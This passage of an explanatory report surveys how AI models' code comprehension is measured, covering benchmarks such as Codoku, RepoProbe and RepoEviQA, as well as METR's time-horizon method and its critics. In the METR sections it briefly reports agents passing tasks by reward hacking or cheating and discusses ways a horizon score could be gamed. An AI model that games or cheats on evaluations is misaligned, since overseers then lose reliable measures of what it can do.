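| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The models in the first four rows used a high reasoning setting, which let them write out intermediate steps before answering. With little room for such steps, GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of even the short runs right. Models seem to work out a program's behaviour mostly by going through it step by step.

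One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates two counts and a running total. The short input has five characters. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, and the right answer is 251,502. A model can work this out without tracing all 1,002 steps, because the nth "01" always adds 2n to the total, so the answer is 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 501) = 501 × 502. The question about values inside the loop is harder to answer this way because it concerns the total after 501 characters, which is in the middle of a pair. The 250 complete pairs give 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the extra zero adds 500, for a total of 63,250. A model that has found the pattern can still make a mistake here, so the low scores on loop values reflect bookkeeping errors as well as poor understanding.

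Longer runs seem harder in themselves. In matched pairs of questions about the same Python program, models at the high setting got only the shorter input right 339 times and only the longer input right 26 times. But the longer input can also make the program take different branches and produce a longer answer, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of length.

The only example of library code is a routine from NetworkX, a Python package for analysing networks, run on 30 inputs. The best model answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and the other settings produced no correct answers. This suggests that success on contest programs may not extend to the code that real projects use, though one routine can't represent libraries in general.

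### Changing the code but not its behaviour

If a model understands what a program does, renaming the variable `total` to `banana` shouldn't affect its answer. To find out how much models rely on names and familiar layouts, researchers rename variables, reorder statements that don't affect each other, turn one kind of loop into another, or add lines that never run, then check that the program still gives the same results.

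Spiess and colleagues replaced names in the CRUXEval functions with names from popular Python projects, so each new name was a common word that didn't fit where it was used.

| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

With the instructions that mention errors, GPT-5.2 scored only 76% even on the original, unchanged inputs, so the wording or the settings may explain its lower scores. Its fall of 23 points is therefore not proof that it had been matching familiar patterns. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point from renaming, so not all leading models depend heavily on names.

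Small models depend on names much more. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that renaming cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 40% on one set of functions and from 83% to 75% on another. The researchers then made the model favour the relevant code by adjusting its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next token. Accuracy on the renamed functions rose to 78% and 85%, slightly higher than with the original names. So the model could follow the renamed code, but without the usual names it gave weight to the wrong parts.

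Models also repair fewer bugs when the code is rewritten. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) rewrote buggy Java functions in ways that still looked natural. On an old and widely published set of bugs, the drop in success ranged from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16% for Llama 3.1. The drop was smaller on bugs from 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, and larger where a model found the original code more predictable, a sign of memorisation. So part of the drop came from the rewritten code no longer matching what the models had memorised, rather than from a failure to follow unfamiliar code.

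For agents, the effect of rewriting tasks also depends on the harness. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on rewritten tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. On Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by the rewriting in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, but the most affected in another harness, OpenCode. One test therefore cannot measure a model's resistance to rewriting in general.

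### When the agent can run the program

An agent can find out what `f` returns by running it, as a programmer would, and a perfect score obtained this way is not evidence of comprehension. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which the model GLM 5.2, once it had a harness, solved all the CRUXEval tasks, each within five minutes.

Their benchmark, Codoku, gives the agent a program with holes in it, which can't run until the agent fills them. The simplest example looks like this, where each word in capitals is a hole for a variable (ID), an operator (OP) or a number (CONST):

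```python
def codoku(a, b):
    c = -CONST
    if (ID OP ID) == -10:
        ID += CONST
    else:
        ID += CONST
    return a + 2 * b + c
```

With a = 10 and b = 20, the finished program must take the first branch and return 1050. The only numbers allowed are one 500 and two zeros. Initially, a + 2b is 50, which is 1,000 too little. Because b counts double, adding 500 to b in the first branch adds the missing 1,000, and c must then be 0. The program enters that branch only if the condition is true, and either a − b or c − a makes it true, since both equal −10. The other branch never runs, so any of the three variables works there. That gives 2 × 3 = 6 solutions among 16,200 ways to fill the holes.

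Even the small puzzles in the test, with about 39 lines of code, have around 10⁷² possible fillings, far too many to try them all. A generator makes new puzzles on demand, so models can't have memorised them. On 300 puzzles, Claude Opus 5 solved 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58%, while three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) solved 28% to 30%. Opus 5 solved 77% of the small puzzles and 50% of the large ones.

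Codoku still measures more than comprehension. Agents may write search programs and test complete solutions, and some used constraint-solving software. They also had at most an hour, $15 and 128 requests to the model per puzzle, and about nine in ten unsuccessful attempts ended at one of these limits. Raising the limits might not help much, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved only eight more of the 100 large puzzles when all three were doubled. Li and colleagues also found that agents usually worked out what values the variables must have at some point in the program, then searched among the few remaining options, which is close to how a programmer reasons about code.

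### Questions about whole repositories

In a repository, the agent has to find the relevant code before it can reason about it. Zhuo and Liu (2026) point out in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* that an explanation has no automatic pass or fail. The agent therefore also has to judge for itself when it knows enough to stop looking.

RepoReason uses a project's own tests to provide the automatic check that is otherwise missing. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, Li, Su and Lyu (2026) took tests from seven Python projects and hid the expected values. For example, a test might check that a cache holds 5 items after a series of operations, and the agent has to work out the 5. It can search and read the code but can't run it. To prevent models from recalling the published tests, Li and colleagues changed the inputs and ran the code to get new answers.

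Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the 2,492 tasks, at 67.0%, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus at 61.0% and GPT-5.2 at 56.9%. DeepSeek scored 73.2% on the original tests. Memorization probably explains some of the difference, but new inputs can also make a question harder. Scores varied widely by project. Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% on toolz, a small library of data-handling functions, and 51% on SymPy, the mathematics library, which supplied 1,000 of the tasks.

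Models often went wrong by using most of the relevant facts but dropping the last one. In one task, an agent had to list the paths of at most two connections between two points in a network. It reconstructed the network and found the paths correctly, but then included paths with three and four connections. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is combining information from many places, ahead of the amount of code to read or the number of steps to follow. It is plausible that needing more sources makes a task harder, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between the number of separate sources and success is no stronger than −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

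*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in older models. When asked which files a test would use, the models usually named files that were involved but left many out. In the clinic's system, that would mean finding the email code but missing the shared date helper.

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond predicting values and tests whether models can answer questions that developers ask. Its 500 questions come from GitHub discussions and cover 50 projects that average about 380,000 lines of code. It excludes bug reports because they often contain error messages that point to the faulty file. Each question comes with an answer that the project's developers or the person asking had accepted, and a checklist of up to four facts from that answer. A language model grades each response out of ten, with nine points for the facts on the checklist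 and one for clarity.

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score of the 20 models tested, 62.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. The checklist gave more consistent scores than asking a model for an overall impression. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation of three models five times, the scores still varied by three to five points, so the difference between the top two means little. GPT-5.2 got 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% of the points for facts, and it gave a perfect answer to only 26% of the questions. Judging the answers by how well they are written would therefore make the models seem to understand far more than they did.

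Yang and colleagues also sorted the low-scoring answers by what went wrong:

| Main fault | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or incomplete explanation | 38.5% | 25% |
| Found the code but misread it | 29.2% | 26% |
| Missed the relevant files | 17.7% | 18% |
| Proposed code changes before understanding the system | 10.4% | 24% |
| Referred to things that don't exist | 3.1% | 6% |

Invented functions and files, a common complaint about earlier models, were the rarest fault. Proposing changes too early may be a habit from training on repair. In one discussion, a user asked for a setting to choose where a program saves its logs, because the program crashed on Windows. Creating a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) requires special permission there. GPT-5.2 explained in detail how to add the setting, but the program would still have crashed in the new location. The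 maintainer's answer was to copy the file instead of linking to it. That is also a code change, so the model's mistake was less in proposing a change than in overlooking why the user wanted the setting.

*RepoEviAgent* (Hu, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, RepoEviQA, which lets agents run the software to check their answers. Agents also explored the repositories and wrote the questions, reference answers and marking criteria, which people then reviewed. The benchmark has 334 questions about 168 projects, and an answer passes only if it meets every essential criterion. GLM-5.3 passed 76.3% of the questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 62.9%, GPT-5.5 51.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24.9%. But GLM-5.3 also helped choose the material for the questions, which may have favoured it.

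Training on similar questions makes a large difference to such scores. Hu trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful attempts at such questions. On part of another question-answering benchmark, SWE-Atlas-QnA, its pass rate rose from 18.3% to 53.3%, and its answers doubled in length. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 36.0% on the full set. The Qwen model probably learned how thoroughly to investigate and how much detail the marking criteria require, and is unlikely to understand software better than Opus 4.7 does. A low score for a model without this training therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with these requirements.

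### Finding the cause of a failure

When software fails while people are using it, engineers investigate using telemetry, the data the system records about itself. Telemetry includes logs, which are messages that programs write as they run; metrics, which are measurements over time, such as memory use; and traces, which follow a single request through every program that handles it. A large system produces far more telemetry than anyone can read.

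In the clinic's last fault, one patient in three still gets the wrong date after the merge. One of the three email processes may differ from the others, or the affected patients may have something in common, such as an older booking form. These explanations predict different results when the wrong emails are grouped by the process that sent them, so an engineer can use that grouping to decide between them. If all the wrong emails came from one process, the booking form is probably not the cause, and the next step is to check which version of the code that process is running.

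Fixing a bug from a description is a much more restricted problem than diagnosing a failure in a running system. A SWE-bench repair task guarantees that the fault lies in the repository and that a patch can fix it. An engineer facing a failure has no such guarantee, since the cause could be a configuration file, a full disk or another company's service. Success is also harder to verify. Suppose emails are wrong because a deployment script skips one of three processes. Restarting all three will correct the emails, but the fault will return with the next update if nobody has found the problem in the script. A test of root-cause diagnosis therefore has to grade the explanation as well as the recovery.

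Two benchmarks from 2025 address this problem. In OpenRCA, models must find the causes of past failures from recorded telemetry, while in ITBench, agents deal with faults in a running test system. Their first results came from older models, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

More recent work tests whether a model can find the faulty code from a bug report, which is one part of diagnosis. In *How Should Agents See Code?*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 152 bug reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each report, the model listed up to ten files that might contain the fault, and the list included the right file 71.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the model maps of the code, which show, for example, which functions call which others or which files depend on which. The best map raised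 the success rate to 82.9%, and every map cut token use by at least a quarter.

The same maps hardly affected repair. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the model solved 49.0% without a map and between 44.3% and 50.6% with one. It may already have been finding the right files in most of these tasks and failing at a later step. A model can therefore get better at locating faults without getting better at fixing them. Including the right file in a list of ten also doesn't show that a model can explain why a kernel fails.

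RepoEviQA has a category of questions about root causes, in which agents can run the code but don't work on a live system. GLM-5.3 passed 81.8% of these questions, GPT-5.5 52.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 27.3%. All five models did worse on questions about concurrency, where several processes run at once and the result can depend on which one acts first. GLM-5.3 answered five of the eight questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash one, and the other three models none. Eight questions are too few for a precise comparison, but concurrency is a plausible weak point because the order of events isn't written anywhere in the code. Codex engineers used GPT-6 Astra to trace a delay to the memory allocator, which shows that a model can help with faults in running systems, although the engineers were there to guide it.

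### Finding security flaws

Developers write code and tests with ordinary use in mind. The clinic's tests may confirm that patients can see their own appointments without checking that nobody else can. Many security flaws arise this way, when a program does everything its developers intended and also something they never considered. To find an unknown flaw, a model has to work out what the system allows and compare that with what it should allow, without a bug report to start from.

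This makes the discovery of new flaws good evidence of comprehension, provided that someone confirms the flaws are real. But a model could also find flaws by recognising code that resembles published examples. *AgentXploit* (2026) partly checks for this in an automated system that looks for weaknesses in software for building AI agents. The researchers took 20 known flaws, renamed the functions, classes and variables around them, removed the comments and moved the files. Across 60 attempts, the system found the flaw 43 times before the changes and 41 times after, a difference that could easily be chance. The system evidently didn't need the original names or comments, but it could still have recognised the structure of the code, which the changes left intact.

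Understanding how functions connect may also help a model repair security flaws. In the study by Sepidband and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 fixed 34.3% of 166 vulnerabilities when given a map of which functions call which, and 28.9% without it. The difference is only about nine vulnerabilities, so this is weak evidence.

The best-known case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company attributed the leap to general gains in coding. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

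Exploiting a known flaw requires a precise understanding of how one part of a program behaves under unusual conditions, while finding an unknown flaw also requires understanding the rest of the system well enough to know where to look. Epoch AI's review supports the claim of a leap more clearly for understanding a single fault in detail than for surveying a whole system. If Anthropic's explanation is right, practice at ordinary programming also taught the model a good deal about how programs behave outside their intended use. Outsiders can't easily test that explanation, because they don't know what the model trained on.

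### Does a successful repair prove understanding?

When an agent fixes a bug in a project it has never seen, and the patch passes the hidden tests and satisfies the maintainer, it is natural to conclude that the agent understood the program. It had to find the fault among thousands of functions, work out why the code misbehaved, and avoid breaking anything that depended on it. Doing this without understanding would take extraordinary luck, and agents succeed too often for luck to explain it.

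Older benchmarks have a serious problem, which is that the agent may have remembered the fix. Results from De Koning and colleagues suggest that this affected the repair scores of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. New or private tasks don't have this problem, and the leading models solve many of those too.

A harder objection is that agents, like some programmers, can succeed by trial and error without understanding why their patch works. But reading an error message correctly takes some understanding, and a large program has too many possible edits for blind guessing, just as Codoku has too many possible fillings. Still, tests and error messages give the agent some information it would otherwise have to work out from the code. An agent that needs 30 attempts therefore gives weaker evidence of understanding than one whose first patch is right, though both receive the same score.

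There is also direct evidence that a model can improve at comprehension without improving at repair. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its repair score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. If repair depended on understanding, and predicting outputs measures understanding, the repair score should have risen too.

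The experiment is evidence against treating output prediction as a measure of all comprehension, but it is much weaker evidence that agents repair code without understanding it. A small model that solves fewer than one task in five may be failing for other reasons, such as losing track of a long job, and those failures would hide any benefit. Also, an agent that can run code has little need to predict its output. It has to choose which code to run and work out what the result implies, which CRUXEval doesn't test.

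The strongest remaining objection is that an agent may need to understand only part of a program to fix a bug. To fix the clinic's confirmation email, an agent needs to know about time zones, the date helper and the code that calls it. It doesn't need to know how payments work or why the clinic runs three email processes. Test results are consistent with this objection. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81%, yet on RepoProbe no model gave complete answers to more than 28% of the questions. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in how strictly they are marked. But a developer's question can concern any part of the design, while a bug report usually concerns a small part of it.

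Successfully repairing unfamiliar code is good evidence that an agent understood the code around the fault, but weak evidence that it understood the rest of the system. A better test would also ask the agent, after its patch passes, to predict what some other change would break, and would then make that change to check the prediction.

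## Measuring difficulty by the time people need

Scores on Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and RepoProbe can't be compared with one another, and each benchmark stops being useful once the best models pass nearly everything in it. METR, which ran the merge study, avoids both problems by measuring difficulty as the time skilled people need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. With this measure, models from 2019 and 2026 can be compared on one chart, even though no single set of tasks would suit both.

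### Timing people and running the model

METR built its first collection from three sets of tasks that differ greatly in length. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers most of the range in between. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores every task.

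Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks. The agent has to write code that processes payments from different time zones in different currencies without counting any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes.

To get these times, METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people usually make about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts, which gives equal weight to being twice as fast and twice as slow. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the task's human time is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75.

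METR then runs the model in a harness, six times per task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore any attempt that passed by cheating. This leaves a list of passes and failures for each model, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to the list, which gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes people a time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

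Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is 1/2. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from one minute to two.

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

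### Working through Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve. Setting p to 0.8 at 27 minutes gives

b × log₂(289/27) = ln(0.8/0.2)

b × 3.42 = 1.386

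b ≈ 0.41

For a one-hour task, b × log₂(289/60) is about 0.92, so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.92)) ≈ 0.71

The same calculation gives the predicted success rate at any length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) fall slowly as tasks get longer, by about a third with each doubling of length. An employer who needs work to be right four times in five would therefore need to give Opus 4.5 tasks less than a tenth as long as its headline figure, which is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

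A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

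The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve can't fit short and long tasks separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges this in a note on the method's limitations, and it may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. With the same 50% horizon but a curve twice as steep, its 80% horizon would have been about 90 minutes.

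Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the assumed shape. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that this growth may have sped up in 2024. A revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

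In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the tasks were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. Here are six of them, with 95% intervals for the new estimates:

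| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5 didn't change between the two measurements, but its horizon rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made less difference. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. A model's horizon therefore depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it.

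Version 1.1 mostly lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones, so it also shows faster growth. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

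By spring, the new collection was also becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), introduced tasks that take people much longer. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well on tasks that require judgement.

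Much of the difference between the new doubling time of about 110 days and the earlier seven months comes from the choice of starting date. The new figure falls between version 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and for models since 2024, so it is better evidence that the fast growth of recent years has continued than that growth has become faster still. A rough check using only the end points gives a similar rate. Going from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, though the tasks changed in between.

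### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

METR can make a precise estimate of a model's horizon when the model passes most shorter tasks and fails most longer ones. When a model passes nearly every task, METR has few failures to help it estimate where the curve should fall.

Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 30 hours, so the estimated horizon is longer than any task in the test. If the test has only ten 16-hour tasks, one more pass (70%) would raise the estimate to about 91 hours, and one more failure (50%) would lower it to 16 hours.

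METR's intervals reflect this problem. To calculate them, METR draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026). It fits a new curve to each sample, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. When a sample leaves out the few long tasks that the model failed, the curve hardly falls and the horizon becomes extremely long. The upper limit therefore tends to be much further from the estimate than the lower one.

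On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to more than 21 hours. The longer tasks in version 1.1 brought the upper limit down to about 12 hours. The interval was wider again for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Adding long tasks fixes this only if somebody knows how long they take people. Timing four professionals on a 20-hour task takes 80 hours of skilled work, and some of the four may fail. In version 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the original collection. The other times are estimates from experts or from the people who tested the tasks before release. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR used such estimates for 29% of the tasks in the whole collection. The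 scale is therefore least certain for the longest tasks, the range where the newest models fall.

### Tidy tasks

Many critics object that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace office workers, and bases part of the argument on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which favours work with a definite answer. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. They rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and their mistakes rarely do lasting damage, whereas a programmer fixing the clinic's emails could delete its appointments.

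METR largely accepts this. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. Models also did much worse in the merge study when maintainers judged their patches. Many people use METR's chart to support broader claims than METR makes. METR claims only to measure performance on self-contained, well-specified technical tasks, and on those the growth is very large.

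Witkin is right that the chart can't support a forecast about whole occupations, but goes too far in doubting that it measures anything substantial. The tasks may be artificial, but the longest still take people many hours, and the models of 2023 could not do them. If the tasks' tidiness alone explained the results, it should have helped the older models too.

*How to game the METR plot*, by Shashwat Goel, warns that success on a few very long tasks, through luck or training on similar problems, can greatly raise a model's horizon even if the model does badly on tasks of two to four hours. Goel cites Opus 4.5 as an example. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it hard to train on them directly, but a company could still train a model on the same kinds of work.

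### The people with the stopwatches

Witkin also objects that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample drawn from its own circle. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are a reasonable group for measuring expert times, but they aren't typical programmers, and with four attempts per task, the measured times depend a lot on chance.

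Selecting for fast testers makes tasks look shorter, which lowers every model's horizon. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers start with no knowledge of the project and so work at the speed of a newcomer. Someone who maintains the clinic's software might fix the time-zone bug in 20 minutes, while an equally skilled freelancer might need two hours to find the date helper and work out what else uses it.

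Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If two of four people finish a task, in 2 hours and 8 hours, and the other two give up after 10, METR would record √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. A model that solves the task then gets credit for a four-hour task, although three of the four people needed at least 8 hours.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much these problems matter by recalculating the horizons in late November while treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the models' intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one tester and another would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3. If the same factor applied to the newest tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

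The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too short by that factor, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The conclusion that horizons double every few months is therefore much more reliable than any particular horizon in hours.

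The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR. In that case, the recorded times would be too short mainly for long tasks. The newest models would then have longer horizons than reported, and horizons would have grown faster.

### Two assumed straight lines

METR's method assumes two linear relationships, and critics have questioned both. The first is that, for each model, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the time people need for a task doubles. The second is that the logarithm of the horizon in the chart of progress rises by the same amount every month.

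Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption about human time in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Here a is a model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f can curve but never decrease, and it is the same for every model. METR's formula is the special case in which f is a straight line. In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian also allowed tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty. They compared the methods by fitting each one to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been used for testing. Both flexible versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although for most individual models the difference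 was too small to be certain.

They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Elsewhere f is close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. Some of the doublings in the years after GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, probably took little improvement. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so this finding changes estimates of past progress more than the current figures.

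Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons match their own estimates of each model's ability (*a*) almost perfectly once both are on the same scale. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons.

METR had considered a flexible curve itself. In its January note, it gave simplicity as one reason for not using one, and described the 80% horizon as an afterthought. A reader's reply to *How to game the METR plot* offers the stronger defence that many other curves also produce an exponential trend. ErnestScribbler's results also support the trend, which held up under different treatments of the human times. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had been adding a penalty to the calculation and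 so wasn't finding the best-fitting curve. The Opus 4.5 figures above predate that correction.

The straight line through the horizons over time matters most to forecasters. In March 2025, METR compared an exponential trend with one of steady growth and one that accelerates towards infinity, and the exponential fitted much better. But in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss fitted four plausible trends to the version 1.1 data and found that they fitted almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to about 270 hours a year later, while the original seven months leads to about 90.

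Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows how human time relates to difficulty for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again, in which case horizons would rise quickly with little real improvement, or it might increase steeply, in which case they would seem to stall.

### What a horizon of 27 hours does not mean

The hours in a 27-hour horizon are the time a person would need, not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent that runs for days on a problem an expert could solve in an afternoon shows stamina, but solving it counts only as completing an afternoon-long task.

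The agent also can't be trusted with a 27-hour task, because it fails half the time at that length. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is much shorter. If the newest models' curves were as flat as Opus 4.5's, their 80% horizon would be about two and a half hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview, the strongest model on METR's earlier chart.

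A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours, or more than three working days. METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or a freelancer. Naam cites estimates that a specialist might be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer, and at that rate the specialist would finish a 27-hour task in under three hours. An employee's week also includes unclear requests, colleagues who disagree and work that no program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows, from the company's records of its own research, that in October agents completed 46% of tasks estimated at two to four hours, well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest.

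METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could share the work. In a genuine 27-hour task, later steps depend on what went wrong in earlier ones, as when each repair to a complicated system exposes another fault.

The figure applies to technical work with checkable answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, where the horizons grew similarly but differed greatly in length. Human time may not be a good measure of difficulty in those fields. On questions about videos, METR found little relation between how long people took and how often models succeeded, so a horizon in hours would have meant little.

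## How coding compares with models' other abilities

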